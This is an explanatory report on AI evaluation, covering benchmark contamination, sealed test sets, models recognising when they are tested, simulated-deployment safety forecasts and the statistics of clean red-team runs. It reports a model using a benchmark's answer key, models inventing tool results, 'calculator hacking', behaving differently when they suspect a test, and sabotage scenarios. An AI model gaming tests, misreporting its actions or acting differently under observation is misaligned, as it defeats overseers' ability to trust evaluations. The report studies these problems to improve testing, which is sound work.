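Some developers now screen for memorised solutions. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe headline scores that exclude SWE-bench problems showing signs of memorisation. *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, compares successful solutions with the official ones and finds them too different to have been copied verbatim. This comparison would miss the `edit_only` case, where the model needed to remember only one name.

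### Close variants of the questions

Training data can also contain a test problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that would teach a model enough to solve a particular test question. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data include a different program that does the same thing.

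The search covered all the later training data and 1% of the pretraining data. It found at least one variant for every MBPP question and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. An AI model made the final judgement on each pair, and a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs suggested that the model missed more variants than it wrongly identified. Developers' usual filters look mainly for matching strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the variants.

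Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how much training on variants raises scores, using MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They wrote four variants of each question in one half of MuSR and mixed them into 10,000 training examples, matching the rate they had estimated for a typical MBPP question. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data, a gain that deleting the exposed questions would not remove. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the variants made up 5% of the training data and part of the gap for Olmo came from a fall in the clean model's score.

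The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests that the models had learned something specific to MuSR. This evidence is weak for Olmo, because it scored close to chance on the related benchmark both before and after training. But training on variants of MBPP questions raised Olmo's score on a different programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%, so it may have taught Olmo something useful about programming.

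Developers can filter by meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find exact matches, near-duplicates and similar content. Such a comparison is much harder for a pretraining set, which contains trillions of words.

### Training on the kind of task tested

A model may have trained on the kind of task a benchmark tests without having seen any of its questions or close variants. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. Developers may add question-and-answer exercises to pretraining, or choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an open version of the practice, which ranks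 documents by similarity to benchmark questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, meaning models that have had only pretraining. They divided them at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise.

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic.

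They then gave all 56 models the same fine-tuning before each test, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead disappeared. To check the method, they gave some of the older models extra task training, which produced a similar lead. Fine-tuning all the models again removed it.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
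|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with extra task training over those without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Memorised questions are an unlikely explanation for the newer models' lead, because the lead depended on the question format. The newer models had mostly become better at picking a letter in multiple-choice questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead when scored that way, but they led by 11 to 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice. When the researchers switched MMLU from lettered multiple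 choice to the probability-based method, the lead shrank to 0.8 points.

The proposed correction is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. But Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by over 16% depending on which training set they used. Their alternative trains each model on one solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Models did about as well on questions kept out of this training, which suggests that the method does not simply leak the test.

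With this correction, fine-tuned maths models lost almost all of their average 27-point lead over their base model. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a lead, so some of the gains were real improvements in reasoning. All these experiments used fairly small models with public weights. Outsiders can't apply the correction to a closed model unless its developer lets them fine-tune it.

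### Whether such training is a fault

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this kind of training cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Koyejo warns about the effect of this kind of training on model rankings, but agrees that it is not cheating.

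If a score is meant to show that a model, as delivered, will do well on multiple-choice exams, then practice on such exams improves the ability that matters, and correcting for it would hide a gain that benefits the user. But the same practice is a reason to distrust the score as evidence that newer models know more than older ones, since the newer models' lead on MMLU nearly vanished when the format changed.

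A firm that wants a base model to fine-tune for its own work should compare the candidates after giving each the same training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call this comparing the models' potential. Ordinary testing remains useful for models that people will use as they are. In a post on this work, Zhang (2026) reports that across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical order. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks rank a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time.

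Lack of practice can also make a score too low. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly on a benchmark of clinical decisions before their correction and about as well as doctors after it.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a broader objection to their own work, that developers could train models on all common tasks, in which case it might not matter whether the models can handle anything else. This is a fair defence of using a score as evidence about common tasks, but it doesn't support claims about unusual ones.

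### Fresh questions of matched difficulty

The most direct check for leaked questions is to write new ones that are equally hard. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the two sets match in human solve rate, number of solution steps and answer magnitude. Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while leading models showed little or no gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests leakage.

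This check doesn't detect training on the same kind of task, because such training improves scores on new questions as much as on old ones. It can also miss leaks in strong models. Suppose an assistant gets 88% of new questions right and has memorised 30% of an old test. If it gets 95% of the memorised questions right and 88% of the rest, it scores 90.1% on the old test, 2.1 points higher than on the new questions. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin of error for the gap is about 2.8 points, so a gap this small could be due to chance. A model that gets only 50% of new questions right would show a gap of 13.5 points after the same leak. The small gaps for leading models on GSM1k therefore don't prove that they had never seen GSM8K.

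The new questions come from a new test distribution, however carefully their writers match the old one. This change alone can lower scores, as it probably did on the re-created ImageNet test. *Excess Separability* recommends first checking whether superficial features can distinguish the old questions from the new. If a classifier using only those features does no better than chance, the two sets match at least in those respects.

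### Reworded variants

Rewriting existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or the starting code of known programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison between original and changed versions on 89 tasks with two recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Their success rates were 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower on the changed versions, a difference of about 12 and 14 tasks.

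A fall like this can reveal that a model relies on the original details, but the test misses learning that survives the rewriting, as happened with much of it in the MuSR experiment. The test distribution also now consists of edited questions, which may be harder or less natural than the originals. Testers can check for this by giving both versions to a model that finished training before the benchmark existed, since memory can't explain a fall in that model's score.

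### Questions dated after training

Testers can also score a model only on questions that appeared after its training ended. LiveCodeBench does this with dated problems from programming competitions. If the dates are right, the training data cannot have included exact copies of these problems. It may still have included older variants, and later models may be trained on the problems once they are public.

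Newer questions also differ from older ones in subject, difficulty and the software they use. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns that a difference in scores between an old benchmark and a new one therefore does not isolate the effect of memorisation. A model might do worse on this year's programming problems because they use a library it never learned.

*BenchChecker* (2026) keeps the old benchmark but removes the problems that a model has probably seen. One criterion is whether the project and its fix were in public code before the model's training ended. For the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified, success rates fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark, they fell by up to 55.9%.

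The effect was largest on hard problems. On SWE-bench Verified, all ten entries lost more than a fifth of their success rate on tasks that take a person one to four hours, but less than a tenth on shorter ones. This makes sense, because remembering a solution adds little when a model could have solved the problem anyway. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak and that hard ones therefore hold most of the remaining information. But a hard question that leaks can inflate the score more. Removing problems also changes the mix that remains, so some of the drop that *BenchChecker* measured may be unrelated to memory.

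### Sealed test sets

The strictest precaution is never to publish the questions. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a blind testing programme of July 2026, takes this approach. According to the *AITE Overview*, organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores.

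The first three tests ask models to interpret images. One has 641 trials on quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies. NIST (2026) describes a plan to launch the programme with these three tests and results from a single model, then expand it in four phases towards hundreds of tests. Its leaderboard will report the uncertainty of each score.

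A sealed test protects against exact leakage as long as the data were private and stay private, but it doesn't rule out close variants in other sources. NIST also publishes a plan for each test, so developers can train for the kind of task without seeing the data.

The test distribution depends on which organisations offer data and which offers NIST accepts. In the early phases, NIST will choose partly by how easy a test is to integrate. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, although some generalisation may become possible once there are many more tests.

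Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. Engineers discovered the `get_annotation` problem by reading the test and its description side by side. Outsiders can't do that with a sealed test, so they have to rely on NIST and the data's owners to check the questions.

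## Checking whether the model can tell a test from real use

A sealed test keeps its questions out of a model's training data, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested, because exam questions and staged emergencies often look different from what users send. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good behaviour there is evidence mainly about how it behaves in other tests it recognises. Applying the result to real use requires assuming that the model would behave the same way if it believed the situation was real.

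When a model recognizes a test, the result can be distorted in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it believes someone is testing it, or badly because it believes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Recognizing a test can also change capability scores. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident, reported by Anthropic in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, and used the answer key.

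### A clean run of 500 prompts

Suppose that one model is always safe. Another causes harm on 2% of the prompts that it does not recognise as tests, and never on those it does. Testers send 500 prompts and observe no harm, which is a clean result. The always-safe model was certain to produce it. If the other model recognises each prompt with probability r, independently of the rest, its probability of a clean result is

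(1 − 0.02 × (1 − r))^500.

The likelihood ratio in favour of the always-safe model is 1 divided by this probability. The last column is for a reader who thought the two models equally likely before the test.

| Probability of recognising each prompt | Clean result favours the always-safe model by | Probability afterwards that the model is always safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |
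| 50% | 150 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 90% | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 99% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If the model recognises 90% of the prompts as tests, testers could make up most of the loss by sending ten times as many, since 5,000 prompts without a harmful response would favour the always-safe model by about 22,000 to 1. But this works only if the model recognises some prompts and misses others. Prompts in one test often share a format, so a model may recognise all of them or none. Extra prompts then add little, as with a benchmark that may have leaked as a whole. If there is a 90% chance that the model recognises the whole set, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.1 to 1 (1 / 0.9), however many prompts testers send.

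In any row of the table, a harmful answer would have ruled out the always-safe model, which never gives one. A model's ability to recognise tests therefore weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

The example takes for granted both how often the model recognises a test and what it does then. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for keeping recognition, statements about it and changes in behaviour apart. Each needs its own evidence:

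| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Can the model recognise a test? | How well it sorts transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use |
| Does it say so? | What it writes in its reasoning and answers when nobody has asked |
| Does it behave differently as a result? | How its behaviour changes when recognition changes and the task stays the same |

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

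The choice of real transcripts affects this measure. All six models in one comparison rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, ahead of real conversations with GPT and Gemini models. A tester who compares a model's test transcripts with real conversations with another company's model is therefore partly measuring differences in writing style. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same model family.

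Testers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite similar work by Anthropic, which found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of real conversations. They caution that such signs show how a model represents its situation, not that its behaviour changes.

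A model's statements that it is being tested are easier to find, but their absence proves little. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-5 never mentioned a test during simulated research tasks, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. Models that make such statements also don't always score better. In a DNA design test in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam and Inkling 1T most actively considered how a grader would judge them and searched for files about grading, though they found nothing useful. GLM-5.2 hardly mentioned grading. Inkling 1T and GLM-5.2 both passed every attempt, while Beam passed 82%.

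According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research (2025) found causal evidence that models take covert actions less often when they are aware of a test. The effect is not universal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about a test changed their answers little, if at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests.

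A correlation between recognising a test and behaving safely is not enough to show that recognition changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. An obviously dangerous task might both look more like a test and make a model more careful, which would produce this gap even if suspicion had no effect. In one episode, a model's reasoning described the environment as a simulated evaluation and considered that it might be right to refuse, but the model then carried out the hazardous instruction.

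### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. For a given behaviour, such as deceiving the user, they define

Evaluation Differential = rate in test-like contexts − rate in contexts like real use,

with the same tasks in both. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and a developer claims that it will do so in at most 10% of cases in use. If the Evaluation Differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5% − (−20%) = 25%, so the claim is false although the test seemed to support it. The 20 points are an assumption for illustration. Nobody has measured them.

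Testers cannot see this difference in an average score. Suppose they present a task equally often in test-like and realistic contexts. One model shows the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in realistic ones, while a second shows it half the time in both. Both average 50%, but the Evaluation Differential is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. More runs would make the averages more precise but would not distinguish the models. Testers have to report each context separately, as they did with routine and hard questions.

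How much a difference matters depends on the claim:

| Vishwarupe and colleagues' label | Typical claim | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The model is able to do this | It stands for the conditions that the testers observed |
| Degraded | The model does this in 5% of cases in use | The test can limit the rate in use but cannot give a single figure |
| Inverted | The model does this in at most 10% of cases in use | It fails if the rate in use is far enough above the test rate |
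| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can measure the difference | It remains open until someone finds the missing evidence |

A model can also behave differently in tests and in real use without recognising the test. AISI found that flattery and excessive agreement varied by 24 points on its scale depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. The table applies in the same way, because a reader who wants to predict behaviour in use needs the size of the difference whatever its cause. Vishwarupe and colleagues worked only from published reports and did not measure a difference themselves. Measuring one requires a set of realistic contexts, and they want outsiders to be able to challenge a developer's choice of contexts.

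### Predicting safety by replaying real conversations

Real conversations are an obvious source of realistic contexts. In a July 2026 study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used them to estimate how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying information.
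2. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use a grading model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the responses.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the strictest test. The researchers registered forecasts before that model's release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before they first looked at the real rates. They therefore finished the final forecasts after the release, but without knowing the outcome.

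The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
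| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 predictions for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, which one could learn from the previous model. Comparing the simulation with the assumption that rates will not change is a harder test. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the observed rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did best where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 such categories.

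OpenAI's traditional alternative to the simulation is a set of prompts that provoked misbehaviour in the past. Both methods covered 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, and the difficult prompts 7. The simulation could also help developers notice new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit of a simulated release would have found it beforehand, though this is only one case, examined in retrospect.

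The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues checked whether such errors came from the choice of conversations or from differences between the simulation and the real product. The largest errors came mostly from those differences, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A representative sample of conversations is not enough for an accurate forecast if the tools work differently in the test than in the real product.

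### Signs of awareness in simulated and traditional tests

The study also used three measures to compare how often GPT-5.2 showed test awareness in real use and in traditional evaluations. For the first, separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the other two, monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test for behaviour its developers do not intend) and for reasoning about how people oversee and judge it.

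| Sign of awareness | Real use | Traditional alignment evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9% or more |
| Its reasoning states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% |
| Its reasoning considers the oversight process | 0.12% | 61.87% to 76.03% |

The two signs in the model's own reasoning were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more frequent in the alignment evaluations than in real use. In the simulated conversations, the rates of all three signs were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This comparison covers only signs of awareness and does not measure how accurately the simulation predicts misbehaviour.

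The model should suspect a test as often during evaluation as it does in real use. This matters more than keeping the rate low. Some real conversations also look like tests, often because users are trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, and a representative sample should include them. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will behave better in those conversations too.

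These rates show how much replaying conversations might help in the earlier example. If the model recognised 98.9% of prompts in a traditional test, 500 prompts without a harmful response would favour the always-safe model by only 1.1 to 1. Even if it took 14% of simulated conversations for tests, 2.6 times the rate for real ones, the ratio would be about 5,900 to 1. This calculation assumes that the model recognises each prompt independently of the others and that it suspects a test as often during a task as when someone asks whether it is being tested. It could well suspect one less often during a task, which would make a clean result on a traditional test more informative than the calculation suggests.

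### New uses and rare events

Simulated deployment can find only failures that the sampled conversations provoke. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. A run without failures is therefore limited evidence about rare harms, even if no model can recognise the test. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the measured failure rates to account for this.

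New uses are harder to cover because the sampled conversations are with an earlier model. If people start using a more capable model for different work, or the developer connects it to new tools, the old conversations may not trigger the new failures, and reweighting them cannot fix this. The forecasts stayed reasonably accurate across GPT-5 models, but Williams and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that they would remain accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

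The study also left out some existing uses, including business accounts, access through the API (the interface for other software), file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. It simulated only the next response, so it did not show how a user and a model influence each other over a long conversation.

Tool use is especially hard to replay because an agent may make hundreds of calls to outside systems. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. A second model compared pairs of real and simulated sessions, and at first it mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the first model also had the original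 session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Outsiders usually lack access to a developer's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent data. An outside tester could accept the larger error when looking for large differences between models. Nobody has yet shown that WildChat works as well for other companies' models, and it contains little of the long, tool-based work that agents now do.

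### Awareness from the task or the environment

Conversation logs have few examples of dangers that have not yet occurred in use, so AISI invented such situations for its case study. Souly and colleagues had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where the models had opportunities to sabotage safety research. A language model played the users and the computer systems.

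A model may suspect a test because of the environment, for instance because a tool returns implausible results, or because of the task itself, however good the simulation is. To separate these two sources of awareness in the case study, the researchers took real coding sessions from AISI and simulated the same tasks. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the test.

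On these ordinary tasks, most models did no better than chance, and the best picked correctly 62% of the time. Souly and colleagues take this as evidence that, for the models they tested, they had largely removed the clues in the environment. On the sabotage tasks, the same models could tell the simulations from real sessions. Their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject, which came from the task rather than the environment.

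Human reviewers confirmed no sabotage by any of the models. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models often went on to treat the situation as real, so mentioning a test doesn't necessarily mean that a model believed it was in one. The absence of confirmed sabotage is evidence against frequent sabotage in these scenarios. But because the models could recognise the sabotage scenarios when asked, it is weaker evidence about real research than the same result would be on tasks they could not distinguish from real work. Souly and colleagues also caution that a model might sabotage research only under conditions that their study did not create.

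### Making staged tests more realistic

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., September 2026) describes *critique refinement*, a method intended to make such simulations more realistic. The model that runs the simulation drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under test criticises the drafts and chooses the most realistic one. The researchers then asked the tested model to compare finished simulations with transcripts of real use. A model that could not tell them apart would rate the simulation as more realistic in half of the pairs.

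| Model under test | Simulation judged more realistic, before | After critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The models also mentioned tests less often after refinement, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat spontaneous mentions as a lower bound on awareness. They treat a model's ability to tell transcripts apart when asked as closer to an upper bound. Most of these simulations were still easy to recognise when a model was asked to tell them apart from real use.

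Another method is to run the tested model inside the software it would use in practice, such as the coding tool Claude Code. For Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of coding simulations judged more realistic from 9% to 21%. It didn't reduce spontaneous mentions of testing, and the gains for most of the other models were not statistically significant.

The researchers repeated AISI's check by simulating 50 real coding tasks and comparing each simulation with the original session. Even with the task held fixed, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each preferred the simulation in fewer than 20% of pairs with either method. In the AISI study, the best model was wrong in 38% of its comparisons on ordinary tasks. The results show that AISI's success with the environment cannot be assumed to carry over to newer models, but they don't show how fast recognition is improving, because the two studies used different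 models and simulations.

Greater realism can also change what a test measures. After refinement, GPT-5.5's simulations followed the intended scenario less closely, scoring 0.73 instead of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. For all four models, the simulated requests became subtler and developed more gradually. Ratings of concerning behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5, partly because the realistic scenarios no longer contained the situations that had most often provoked that behaviour. A change in behaviour after refinement may therefore come from lower awareness of being tested, a different test distribution, or both. Testers would have to keep the scenarios the same to isolate the effect of awareness.

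### Situations that testers cannot stage

Souly and colleagues suggest that some tests may remain recognisable however good the simulation becomes. Many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use, so a model that knows roughly how people use it could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test. A better simulation would not remove that suspicion, because the task itself prompts it. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly conclude that if a task exists only as a test, nobody can define realistic contexts to compare it with, so a claim about behaviour in real use remains undetermined.

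Souly and colleagues reply that if the same tasks occur in deployment, they should raise the same suspicion there, so the test remains a reasonable guide to real use. For example, a model might cause harm in 10% of the high-stakes tasks it believes are real and in none of those it believes are tests. If it suspects a test 80% of the time in both settings, it causes harm in 2% of tasks in both, and the test result is accurate. But if it suspects a test 80% of the time in simulations and only 20% of the time in real use, it causes harm in 2% of simulated tasks and 8% of real ones. The reply is sound if suspicion is equally common in both settings, but testers cannot check that for a task that no model has yet done in real use.

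A test that the model can recognise still supports some claims. If a model sabotages research in a staged scenario, it is capable of doing so, whether or not it suspected a test. If testers also know that suspicion only ever makes the model safer, the rate of harm they observe is a minimum for real use, but they rarely know this. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work on Gemini agents in which more realistic environments, together with fewer nudges to misbehave, reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. If recognising a test had been keeping the agents well behaved, more realism should have increased sabotage, although the change in nudges could also explain the drop.

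Testers can also wait for real examples. Once people routinely give one model a kind of high-stakes work, testers can use its sessions as contexts for testing the next model, as OpenAI has begun to do with internal coding. This comes too late for the first model given that work. If that model gets a clean result in a staged test, the score supports claims only about its behavior in staged tests, so claims about real high-stakes work need other evidence.

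## Judging what a test run with no failures shows about rare harms

Even a model that never recognises a test can pass it without a failure and still cause harm, if the harm is too rare to be likely to appear in the test. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving none in 520 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates which claims a test with no failures can support at different harm rates. It is a July 2026 preprint by a single author in the research group of APIsec, a security company. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them. The calculations used here are correct, and readers can put other harm rates into the same formulas.

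### An upper bound from zero failures

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer with probability p to each prompt from the test distribution, independently of the others. Its probability of answering n prompts without harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Kaur credits it to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who discussed zero counts in a 1983 article in the medical journal JAMA, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

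The bound is an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is compatible with any true rate from zero to 5,700 harmful answers per million similar prompts. A run ten times as long, also with no harmful answers, would make the bound ten times lower.

The upper bound on the harm rate also depends on the grader. If the grader notices 80% of harmful answers, the 0.57% bound applies only to noticed harm, and the bound on all harm is 0.57% / 0.8, or about 0.72%. Related prompts also raise the bound. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample size is 274 and the rule of three gives 1.1%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly, which gives about 0.8% here.

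The 0.57% limit applies only to the test distribution. If success rates on each kind of prompt stay the same but some kinds are up to four times as common in use as in the test, the limit rises to 2.3%. A result with no failures sets no limit for kinds of prompt that the test could not contain.

### Which rates a clean result can tell apart

People often want to compare two particular harm rates, such as the rate a developer claims and the rate that would worry a regulator. The table makes this comparison for a test of 520 prompts that produced no harmful answers. The likelihood ratio is for the higher rate against the lower one, so a smaller ratio is stronger evidence for the lower rate. The last column applies if the reader thought the two rates equally likely before the test.

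| Higher rate | Lower rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of the higher rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.59 | 37% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The same clean result is nearly conclusive evidence that a model's failure rate is zero rather than 1%, but it barely helps to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. The earlier figure of 24,000 to 1 for 500 clean prompts compared an always-safe model with one that fails on 2% of prompts. If the second model failed on 0.1% instead, those 500 prompts would favour the always-safe model by only 1.6 to 1.

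A developer can make a test run with no failures look impressive by comparing it with what would be expected at a harm rate that nobody considered likely. The comparison is useful when it uses a harm rate that would change the decision. If a regulator would block a model with a harm rate of 0.1%, strong evidence against a rate of 1% is not enough for the regulator to decide.

### The evidential ceiling

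Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds between acceptable and elevated risk, given a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a run with no failures is the strongest evidence of acceptable risk that the test can give, so the ceiling in that direction is the factor by which such a run moves the odds. Rescoring or regrouping the same graded answers cannot raise this ceiling.

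To find the number of prompts a developer needs, Kaur compares a harm rate p with a lower rate rp. In most of the examples r is 0.5, because a halving is the improvement that Kaur says safety reports most often claim. A clean result has to bring the likelihood ratio down to some threshold τ:

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n ≤ τ.

Taking logarithms and using the same approximation as before gives

n ≥ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)), approximately.

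For a 1% harm rate and τ = 0.1, this is 2.303 / 0.005, or about 460 prompts. The exact number is 458. The table gives exact numbers for other cases.

| What a clean result should do | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour half the rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
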